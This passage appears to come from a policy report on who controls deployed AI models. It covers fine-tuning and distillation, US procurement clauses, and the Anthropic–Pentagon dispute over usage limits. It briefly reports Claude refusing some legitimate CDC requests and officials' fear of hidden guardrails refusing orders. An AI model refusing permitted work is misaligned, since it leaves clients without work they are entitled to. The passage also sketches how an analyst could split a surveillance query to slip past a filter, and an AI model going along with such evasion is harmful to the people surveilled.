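in place of *W*. Together, *A* and *B* contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original table. Engineers call this small addition an adapter, and they can make one for each task. Apple uses adapters for particular kinds of photo editing, for example.

An adapter is a list of corrections to one specific *W*. When the developer releases a new model, *W* has different numbers and perhaps a different size, so the old corrections are useless. A client that has spent a year tuning a hosted model can't transfer the result to another supplier's model or to the same supplier's next version. Suppose a benefits agency tunes Claude to sort appeals by legal ground. When Anthropic retires that version, the agency must pay to train again, which may take only weeks if it has kept its examples and tests in good order.

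Retraining every weight produces a complete model instead of an adapter, and a client that holds it can run it for as long as it likes. But the client still depends on the developer for improvements, and those in the next release won't appear in the client's version. Until it repeats the work, the client has to choose between its own tuning and the newer model. Tuning also shifts responsibility for safety to the client, because it can weaken refusals that the client wanted to keep, and the developer's safety tests are weak evidence about a model that somebody else has changed.

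Distillation gives a client more independence than fine-tuning does. A strong model answers many questions, and engineers train a second model to give similar answers. The second model has its own weights and runs without the first. Developers have an interest in preventing this, since a client could use it to replace them. Anthropic's main agreement prohibits training, but its service terms make an exception for training within its own fine-tuning service. The right to distil Gemini is probably worth more to Apple than the right to fine-tune it, because the smaller models it produces could keep working after access to Gemini ends, if the contract lets Apple keep them.

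### A model made to order

Apple's finished models are also a good example of a commissioned model, though an unusual one, because Apple did much of the work itself. In June 2026 Apple presented five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices, two run on its own servers, and the fifth is the one in Google's data centres. The larger device model has 20 billion weights, too many for a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps them in storage and loads between 1 and 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. These weights are on the customer's own device, so no host can see what passes through them.

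The companies have described Google's role in different ways. The January statement said that Google's models would be the basis for Apple's. In June, Apple's software chief Craig Federighi said that Apple used none of the models Google supplies to its customers. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports a colleague's explanation that Apple trained four of the five models on proprietary data and refined them with Gemini's outputs. The statements are compatible if Apple used Gemini mainly for this kind of training, called distillation. But Apple also says that all five models grew from a common initial foundation, and its description doesn't make clear whether that foundation included any of Gemini's weights. This could matter in a dispute between the companies, because Google would have a stronger claim over a model that contains its weights.

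Apple controls the models' daily operation to a degree that few clients could match. It wrote its own list of sensitive subjects, trained separate filters for different languages and decides when new versions go out. If Google withdrew its machines, Apple could also move the work to its own servers, where AFM 3 Cloud runs on Apple's chips. Apple's in-house graders were about 10% more satisfied with the text answers of the model in Google's cloud than with those of AFM 3 Cloud, and 14% more satisfied with its answers to questions about images. By that measure, Apple would lose a little under a tenth of the quality on text. The loss would probably be greater on long tasks that require the model to use other software, which are the reason Apple built the larger model.

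Most clients that order a model will have much less to fall back on than Apple, which spent $45.8 billion on research and development in its last financial year, according to Observer, and still develops its own models. A ministry would depend on the developer for nearly all the skill needed, and it might not own what it paid for, as in the UK's £180 million programme. To run, change and replace a commissioned model, a ministry needs a contract that gives it the weights, the training examples, a record of the method and the right to hire another company to continue the work.

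The table shows what a client can usually expect for each of the nine control rights under each of the four arrangements. A particular contract may give the client more or less.

| Control right | Hosted access | Client-hosted deployment | Held weights | Commissioned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide uses | Within the developer's usage policy | Within the licence | Within the licence; the MIT licence sets no limits | As the contract says |
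| Inspect | Can test answers only | Can test answers and examine logs | Can also examine the weights, but rarely the training data | Can examine data and method if the contract provides them |
| Modify | Only through a tuning service, if there is one | Only if the licence allows it, as Apple's reportedly does | Yes, unless the licence forbids it | Yes, if the client gets the weights and the right to change them |
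| Copy and move | No | Seldom | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, if the client gets the weights |
| Decide on updates | Can pin a version while it is on offer | Often, for versions the developer supplies | Yes, but has no claim on the next model | Yes, but a successor needs a new order |
| Monitor | Sees its own use; the developer or host may see it too | Usually sees everything; the developer sees what the terms allow | Sees everything on its own machines | Depends on who hosts the model |
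| Stop | Its own use | Its own use | Its own copies, but nobody else's | Its own use, and all use if it has the only copy |
| Keep running | No | Until the licence ends or the host withdraws | Yes, while the hardware lasts and the licence holds | Yes, with the weights, the machines and a lasting licence |
| Direct the developer's work | No | Little, unless the client is very large | No | For this model, while the contract lasts |

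## Which rights can the client write into the contract, and how are they enforced?

A client can ask a developer for almost any of the nine control rights, including those that the developer's standard terms withhold. A client with a stronger bargaining position when it signs can get more of them, but how useful they are depends on what it can do if the developer later breaches the contract. The US federal government is a good example, because it publishes its procurement rules and spent much of 2026 arguing in public over a standard AI clause.

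### Rights designed for hardware and software

Under the Pentagon's procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), rights in purchased technology depend mainly on who paid to develop it. The contractor normally keeps ownership, and the government receives one of four kinds of licence.

| Licence | When the Pentagon normally gets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
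| Unlimited rights | Public money paid for all the development | Using, changing and disclosing the material for any purpose, and letting others do so |
| Government-purpose rights | Public and private money both paid for it | The same for government work, but no commercial use; usually turns into unlimited rights after five years |
| Limited rights (technical data) or restricted rights (software) | The contractor paid for all of it | Mostly internal use, with little freedom to hand the material to another company |
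| Commercial licence | The contractor already sells the software to the public | Whatever ordinary customers may do, unless the parties agree on more |

A buyer that takes too few rights may be exposed to the hold-up problem for decades. Trope recounts in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the US Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft in government depots but lacked the rights to the technical data, and some suppliers declined to provide it. Congress's auditors concluded in 2006 that the Pentagon should secure such rights early in a purchase, when it has the most leverage.

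AI systems fit these categories badly. The rules define software as instructions for a computer, plus the material needed to recreate those instructions. The short program that runs a model meets this definition, but nobody wrote the weights, and they contain no instructions in the usual sense. A lawyer could call the weights software, technical data or a database, and the government's rights might depend on which category applies. The developer may also have no right to pass on training text that it collected from other people, even if it promises the government that it will.

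Officials write the prompts, so a test based on who paid for the contractor's development work does not cover those prompts. The outputs come from a private model at public expense. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so the outputs may have no copyright. A contract can still settle who may keep, use and disclose them.

Fine-tuned versions are the hardest case, because public money pays for the last small part of the training and private money paid for the rest. DFARS applies the funding test to the smallest practicably separable part. An adapter is a separate file, so if public money paid for all of it, the government has a good claim to unlimited rights in it. Retraining every weight leaves no separable part, so the government could argue that public and private money together produced the whole model. Few developers would risk their main product on that argument.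 The client's rights may therefore depend on the fine-tuning method, and a contract should settle them before the training starts.

Even unlimited rights to copy and change a model would do little for a client with hosted access, because the client never receives the model.

### Who may retrain the model?

Under Project Maven, Google supplied the Pentagon with software that identified vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees protested in an open letter. Google kept to the contract but did not seek another. Such software needs retraining when the cameras, the terrain or the enemy's vehicles change, so a company taking over from Google would have needed the weights, the labelled images and permission to alter the model. Neither side published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which of these the Pentagon had secured.

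In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on such rights, *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*. It advises procurement staff to plan how to secure rights to the training data, weights and supporting documents if a programme will retrain a model or move it between platforms. It also advises them to tell suppliers why the government wants each right, since a request tied to a real need is more credible. The guidance lists goals such as maintaining a system without its original contractor, letting other companies modify it, and transferring it to coalition partners.

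Trope counts nine references to retraining in the fifteen-page guidance, but finds nothing on whether the developer, the Pentagon or a competitor of the developer would do it. In his example, a developer supplies a model for aerial reconnaissance, and the Pentagon later retrains it to select targets for an armed drone. The developer might have refused the second use, so a broad right to modify can undo a limit on use elsewhere in the same contract. Trope expects that some developers won't bid on such terms.

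The guidance acknowledges that some programmes will buy AI as a service, which may "add complexity", but this understates the difficulty. The rights it recommends suit a client that holds the weights or commissioned the model. If the Pentagon rents a hosted model, it can at most ask the developer to retrain it.

### How the route of purchase affects leverage

In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, compares the government's main ways of buying AI. Agencies most commonly buy it as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the government-wide Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). These rules limit what an agency may demand beyond customary commercial terms, so negotiations start from the developer's usage policy and the agency may have to pay for better terms.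 An agency has even less leverage when it adds an AI assistant such as Microsoft Copilot to an existing software licence, because changing the AI terms would mean reopening the whole agreement.

Agencies can also order from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. An agency that orders this way gets GSA's terms and can change little in them. GSA has far more leverage because it can alter every schedule contract at once through a "mass modification" (Inside Government Contracts, 2025).

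A fully negotiated contract under Part 15 of the FAR gives an agency the most freedom to ask for data rights, audits and limits on changes, but it is slow, so agencies in a hurry tend to avoid it. Other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses mainly for research and prototypes, fall outside the FAR. In 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The parties can agree on almost any terms, so a client can obtain unusually broad rights. But the client also loses the protective clauses that FAR contracts include automatically, and a developer with a scarce product can use the same freedom to add its own restrictions.

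An agency that buys through an integrator can enforce the contract only against the integrator. The integrator can't pass on more rights than it got from the developer. If the agency wants notice before a model changes, it must get a promise from, say, Palantir, and make sure Palantir has the same promise from Anthropic.

### The GSA clause

On 6 March 2026 GSA proposed a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for schedule contracts that supply AI. It revised the text in June after industry criticism and issued a final version on 28 September, which took effect on 19 October. The clause is a class deviation, a departure from the agency's codified regulations. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule, with another round of public comment. It applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting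 officers may add it to existing contracts. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November.

**Ownership.** Under GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government owns everything it puts into a system, everything the system produces, and all "Custom Developments", which include fine-tuned models made for it. The contractor keeps the base model. The final version keeps this division but protects contractors better. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that contractors keep tools and materials they developed for many customers, even if they improve these during the contract. Metadata and logs no longer count as outputs that the government owns, so an agency that expects to investigate mistakes should ask for the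 logs separately.

**Training.** Contractors may not use government data to train or improve models for anyone else unless the government expressly allows it. This is hard to check because an agency can't search a model's weights for its own documents. The final clause relies on paperwork, such as written assurances from subcontractors and records of how the contractor vetted them, but a careless contractor could produce these too.

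**Precedence.** The final clause overrides any conflicting terms in a contractor's commercial agreements. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) pointed out that the March draft would have displaced even terms the government had already accepted. This could matter for Anthropic's right to review what clients send to its "Covered Models". If Anthropic sells directly to an agency under the clause, the clause should prevail over any of Anthropic's terms that conflict with it. If an integrator makes the sale, Anthropic has not signed the government contract, so the integrator must either persuade Anthropic to change its terms or risk breaching its own contract with the government.

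**Refusals.** The March draft gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the standard the Pentagon was demanding from its own suppliers. It also barred a system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", but added that this did not require retraining or changes to the weights. A developer would have had to remove a filter that blocked a lawful request, but could have left a refusal that the model had learned in training. An agency would have needed the developer's help to find out whether a filter or the model's training had caused a refusal.

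Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from the sweeping licence in June. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) summarises the final clause and describes a licence to use the model but no ban on refusals. Because a summary can leave out terms, this is weak evidence that the clause has no such ban, and an agency that wants one would need to check its own contract.

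GSA changed several other terms between March and September.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases it covers | All contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Those where a language model is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Foreign AI | A ban that extended to components | A duty to make the most of US systems and to disclose changes made for foreign governments |
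| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles", including a ban on building in partisan judgements | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | At most 25% of the order's value |

### Objections and the government's case

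The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, argued that the March draft would drive suppliers out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure". Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026) warned that contractors would have 60 days to accept the new terms, and that GSA could decline to extend the contracts of those who refused. Many contractors would also be responsible for developers they had no direct contract with.

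After the June revision, the Professional Services Council, another trade association, welcomed the narrower licence but still called the duty to pass terms down the supply chain unworkable for developers of models with public weights (PSC 2026). The objection has some force, because a company that publishes a model and never sees government data can hardly promise to protect that data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews said, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely accepted this principle, and the final clause passes its terms only to subcontractors that handle government data.

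GSA officials said at a public session in July that they wanted to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly, according to Alston & Bird. Tillipman's work gives a stronger reason for including some clause of this kind. She contends that companies' restrictions on government use are a smaller problem than the government's failure to secure audits, data protection and safeguards against lock-in when it buys on commercial terms. Individual agencies seldom have the time or leverage to negotiate these protections, so a central buyer has to do it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that the March draft would undermine its own aims, though the think tank agreed in another filing that GSA was right to seek secure procurement.

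GSA kept data ownership, the ban on training and precedence over commercial terms through both revisions. It gave up the open-ended licence and the ban on foreign components. Even a very large client seems to get rights over its own data more easily than rights over the developer's model.

### Avoiding lock-in

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already told agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, directs them to seek contract terms on knowledge transfer, transparent pricing, and moving data and models to another supplier. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it leaves out many of the military and intelligence uses where replacing a supplier would be hardest.

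The GSA clause makes part of this policy binding on contractors. According to Legal 500, contractors must let agencies export their data in open or standard formats and must not impose restrictions that materially hinder a move to another service. They must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. If the developer retires a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and use its best efforts to provide access to the successor. These terms don't let the agency veto the change. An agency on a schedule contract has roughly the same control over updates as the GOV.UK team had with its pinned version, but it is also warned about changes.

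When the contract ends, the contractor must delete all Custom Developments, including fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Without that direction, an agency could lose a fine-tuned model it owns. Asking for a copy would help little if the custom part is an adapter for a closed model, because the adapter can't run without that model.

The agency's prompts, outputs and test results are more useful, because the agency can take them to any supplier. It might also train a replacement model on the outputs, which Anthropic's ordinary terms forbid. But if the agency owns the outputs under a clause that overrides commercial terms, it can reasonably argue that such training is allowed. A developer that objects should say so before signing.

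### What happens when someone breaks the contract

Under *termination for convenience*, a federal client can usually end a contract whenever that is in the government's interest, without proving that the contractor was at fault. It pays the contractor for work already done, but not for the profits the contractor expected to make later. A private company has this right only if it negotiates for it. Termination doesn't help an agency that needs the model to keep running.

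A *change order* lets the government require different work without ending the contract. In a traditional contract, the contracting officer may alter the specification within the contract's general scope, and the contractor must comply first and settle the price later. The FAR's standard terms for commercial products allow changes only if both sides agree. Since agencies buy most AI as a commercial product, they normally can't order a developer to remove a filter or keep an old version available. An agency that expects its needs to change should weigh this before choosing the quicker commercial purchase.

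The government's most unusual power is to make a contractor keep working during a dispute. Trope explains that the FAR's disputes clause requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" and comply with the contracting officer's decision until the dispute is over. If a developer selling under this clause cuts off an agency because it believes the agency is using its model in a way the contract forbids, the developer may itself be in breach, even if a court later agrees with its reading of the limit. Commercial contracts seldom contain such a duty, and other transaction agreements need not. When the agency buys from an integrator, the duty falls on the integrator, and the developer has to continue only if its contract with the integrator requires it.

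Contractors also have a less formal reason to continue. Federal agencies record how each contractor performs and consult the record when they award new work. Trope thinks this may have influenced Google during Maven. It probably matters most to integrators that depend on government contracts, and less to a developer with millions of other customers.

If the developer stops anyway, the client can terminate for cause and claim the extra cost of a replacement. American courts usually award money for a broken contract rather than order the other side to perform it. Money is a less adequate remedy when the client can't buy a substitute. For example, a ministry might have to suspend casework because no other model passes its tests, and it would find it hard to prove what each lost week had cost.

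The money can also arrive very late. In 1991 the Pentagon alleged default and terminated its contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas for the A-12, a Navy stealth aircraft. The parties did not settle the litigation until 2014. This case is extreme, but even a two-year lawsuit would outlast many AI models.

Injunctions are faster. In late March 2026, about a month after the government acted against Anthropic, a federal district court found the Pentagon's punitive steps unlawful and issued a preliminary injunction against them. But that order stopped the government from punishing a company, which is different from forcing a developer to supply a model.

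A client does better with terms that take effect before any dispute begins. It can require the developer to hand over exported data every month, deliver fine-tuning examples as soon as they exist, and let the client test a successor model while the old one still works. If the developer later abandons the contract, the client won't need a court to obtain what these terms have already provided.

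## Who decides what the system may be used for?

A limit on use matters only when somebody wants to cross it. Somebody then has to notice the request, decide whether the limit covers it, and be able to stop it. In 2025 and 2026, three American companies divided these jobs with their military clients in different ways. Anthropic wrote prohibitions into its terms. OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and ran its own filters. Microsoft, as a host, enforced its terms by switching off services when a client broke them.

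### Prohibitions written by the developer

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, through the company's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for this work was looser than the policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. Both limits were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and when the two signed their agreement in July 2025.

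In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon wants to give its three million staff access to AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon made its demand general policy. In a strategy memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth was mainly concerned with speed. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, and negotiating exceptions with suppliers makes that harder. He also ordered the Pentagon's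 AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum, which affects what "lawful" means in practice because the Pentagon writes some of the rules its staff must follow.

Anthropic's chief executive had a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) opposed mass surveillance on principle and pointed out that US law allows much of it. The government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. "Any lawful use" would therefore permit much of what he wanted to rule out. In a court brief supporting Anthropic, two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), also argued that existing law is inadequate for AI tools that search such large collections of data.

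Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought today's models were too unreliable and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but it did not accept. Anthropic might therefore have dropped the weapons limit as models improved, but better models would have strengthened its case against surveillance.

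The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company having a say at all. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks. He told Amodei that the limits were "just not workable" and that the Pentagon made no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). In a memo of 2 March, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". Anthropic replied that, to its knowledge, the limits had not affected a single government mission, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

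Government lawyers later raised a more technical worry at a July hearing, which Parloff (2026) followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. They argued that a developer could build its moral views into a future model as undisclosed guardrails, which soldiers might discover only when the model refused an order. They cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to every developer's models, and deleting two limits from a contract would not reveal a hidden guardrail.

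A hypothetical question had already damaged the talks. In early December, Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could help to stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the two sides gave starkly different accounts of the missile discussion. Michael later declared in court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael remembers the offer correctly, he had reason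 to reject it, because nobody should have to negotiate an exception during a missile attack.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

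Nolan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* that Anthropic rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer. The last obstacle may have been surveillance. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that the Pentagon had proposed removing a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". This is a second-hand account of one side's version, but it fits Amodei's view that the law leaves this gap open.

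More than an hour before the deadline, the President ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation soon afterwards. The district court found these measures unlawful in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Talks continued after the announcement, and on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The two sides were therefore probably closer on the wording than their public statements suggested.

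Anthropic's limits on use were purely contractual, and it had no practical way to exercise the veto that Hegseth feared. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the scoring system cannot block an answer. The Pentagon already had most of the practical power to decide how the system was used, and the dispute was over the legal right to do so.

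### Limits defined by reference to law

Hours after the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. OpenAI published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had refused, and the limits that follow mostly refer to existing laws and policies.

One clause in the contract bars the Pentagon from letting the model independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, which requires rigorous testing but does not ban them.

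OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to these rules as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, compared the published wording with American contract law and concluded that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The wording gives OpenAI some support because it cites the January 2023 directive by date, which suggests a fixed version. But the sentence about human control mentions only an undated "Department policy", which the Pentagon can rewrite. Hegseth had told officials to revise their AI guidance only seven weeks earlier.

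The surveillance terms changed within days. The February text rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves room for monitoring under some constraint. Records bought from a data broker might not count as private. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced two additions on 2 March. The first bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought commercially. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

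Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, doubts that the additions achieve much. The words "consistent with applicable laws" could reinforce the ban, or they could limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She thinks the text's structure favours the second reading, which leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. The reference to purchased data is a good argument for the first reading. The government may already buy such data lawfully, so there was little reason to mention it in a ban that only repeated the law. A court might accept this argument, but probably long after the surveillance had taken place.

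The word "intentionally" creates a different gap. If an analyst uses the model to look for a foreign spy and it also produces files on a hundred Americans, the Pentagon could say that it never intended to watch them. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products or setting up controls for handling them, but the published wording does neither.

OpenAI relies more on its control of the technology. It runs the model only on cloud servers, keeps full discretion over its filters, and has security-cleared engineers working with the Pentagon. It also argues that an autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon, so a model that runs only in the cloud cannot power one. But a model in a distant data centre could choose a drone's targets before launch, even though the drone may need an onboard model to steer when it loses its connection. Tillipman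 cites a Washington Post report that Claude was already generating proposed targets through Palantir's Maven system in the Iran campaign.

The published wording doesn't settle what happens when a filter blocks a lawful use. The Pentagon could rely on "all lawful purposes" and the January memorandum, and OpenAI on its discretion over the filters. OpenAI might also cite a phrase requiring use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", though this more naturally means the Pentagon's own protocols. In practice the request would be blocked at first, because OpenAI runs the filter. The Pentagon could then demand a change, end the contract or give the work to a competitor.

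OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to see the balance of power similarly. According to Tillipman, he told staff that they do not get to make operational decisions. He hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, presumably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

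By early March the Pentagon had brought xAI into its classified work and was trying to add Google, according to Fortune (2026). Michael wanted to give all the suppliers "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy, and OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every laboratory. But the developers' filters would still differ under identical contracts. If one developer's filter blocks a request, an official with access to several models can try another, so in practice the most permissive model would determine which uses are possible.

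OpenAI runs filters that can block a request immediately, while Anthropic could neither see nor interrupt the use of Claude Gov. This counts against Tillipman's view that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk that a supplier would disable a system mid-operation. OpenAI kept more practical power than Anthropic had, but largely gave up the authority to decide what the limits mean.

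### Limits enforced by a host

A host can enforce limits on a system that somebody else built. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, since 2022. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

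Microsoft did not open the ministry's files during the review because it had promised its clients privacy. The investigators instead used the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. These contained evidence that the ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the journalists' report. Such records show a host how much storage a client rents and where, but not whether a file holds phone calls or a payroll. Smith acknowledged that the journalists had sources with information that Microsoft could not access.

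Microsoft faced the same problem in an earlier review. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. But it added that it cannot see what clients do with its software on their own machines, so the review could not rule out such use.

Microsoft announced the shutdown fifty days after the first article. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft could withdraw from the surveillance but could not stop it. A host that has given up access to its client's data, as Google has done for Apple, would find it even harder to detect a breach. The privacy that a ministry rightly wants for its casework would also protect another client that was breaking the host's terms.

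### One request under each design

Suppose a Pentagon office outside the intelligence agencies buys a month of phone-location records for an American city. An analyst asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest outside a military base, with their home addresses and regular contacts. The office suspects that a foreign agent organised the protest, and its lawyers consider the search legal.

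Under Anthropic's terms, the lawyers might decide that a few hundred people do not amount to "mass" surveillance. Anthropic would probably disagree, but it can't see the request, so it would have to hear about it from the integrator, an official or a journalist. Even asking questions is risky. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, the government cited the question as a reason to distrust the company, although it identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop that use. The analyst gets the list unless Claude's training leads it to refuse.

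OpenAI's terms make the lawyers' job harder because the March wording mentions purchased data. The lawyers would have to argue that only the foreign agent was being tracked and that everybody else's details were incidental. A filter could still block the request, whatever the lawyers thought, but it can assess only what it receives. The analyst could replace names with device numbers, ask which devices were near the base, and then ask where each one spends the night. None of these requests looks much like surveillance by itself. OpenAI's cleared staff might recognise the pattern if they see enough of the analyst's work.

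A host in Microsoft's position would interpret its own terms and could close the account quickly once it decided to act. But location records for one city would hardly stand out among a large client's stored data. The host would most likely learn about the search from a leak, after the analyst had the list.

| | Anthropic's prohibitions | OpenAI's legal limits and filters | Microsoft's terms as host |
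|---|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the limit? | The client at first; Anthropic if it hears of the use | The client, though OpenAI decides what its filters block | The host, once it investigates |
| Who finds out? | The client's staff, and perhaps the integrator | OpenAI, if a filter or its staff recognise the request | The host, if the use is large or somebody reports it |
| Who can stop the use in time? | Only the client, unless the model refuses | OpenAI, before the model answers | The host in principle, but it will probably learn too late |

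OpenAI's design gives the best chance of stopping the analyst, but it would also do the most damage if it wrongly blocked an urgent, permitted request. In Michael's missile scenario, Claude Gov would keep working while the parties argued about the contract, unless the model refused. A host that takes weeks to investigate would not interfere in the first few minutes. But a mistaken filter would stop the work until someone at OpenAI corrected it. A client that accepts a developer's filters should test its most urgent requests on them before it signs, and again whenever the developer changes them. It also needs a named person at the developer who can lift a mistaken block at any hour.

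## Does a developer still control a model after handing it over?

A developer can no longer monitor, change or switch off a model after delivering it into a closed environment run by someone else. But the model still behaves as the developer trained it to, and the client can't know in advance everything it will refuse to do. In 2026, two federal courts considered the consequences for Anthropic and the Pentagon. One found no lawful basis for treating the company as a supply chain risk, but the other decided that the restrictions Anthropic builds into its models helped to justify excluding it.

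### What Anthropic could do after delivery

The fullest account of how Claude Gov was deployed is in Judge Rita Lin's 27 August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's role in the deployment ended once it had provided each model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. It could not read officials' prompts, or access, alter or shut down the running model.

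These facts come from declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and could have contradicted the declarations. The government offered no evidence against them and relied on one for its own argument about testing.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had assumed something different in his four-page memo of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

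A deployed model cannot drift in this way, because training changes its weights but answering prompts only reads them. The maker of a word processor can update it with a patch that rewrites a few lines of code, but to update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and the client has to install it in place of the old one.

Fixed weights don't guarantee consistent results, however. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt may get a useful answer one day and a refusal the next. A model can also become less useful as the world changes, for example when an enemy fields a weapon that did not exist during training. Both problems can occur without Anthropic touching the Pentagon's systems, but an officer who depends on the model still has to allow for them.

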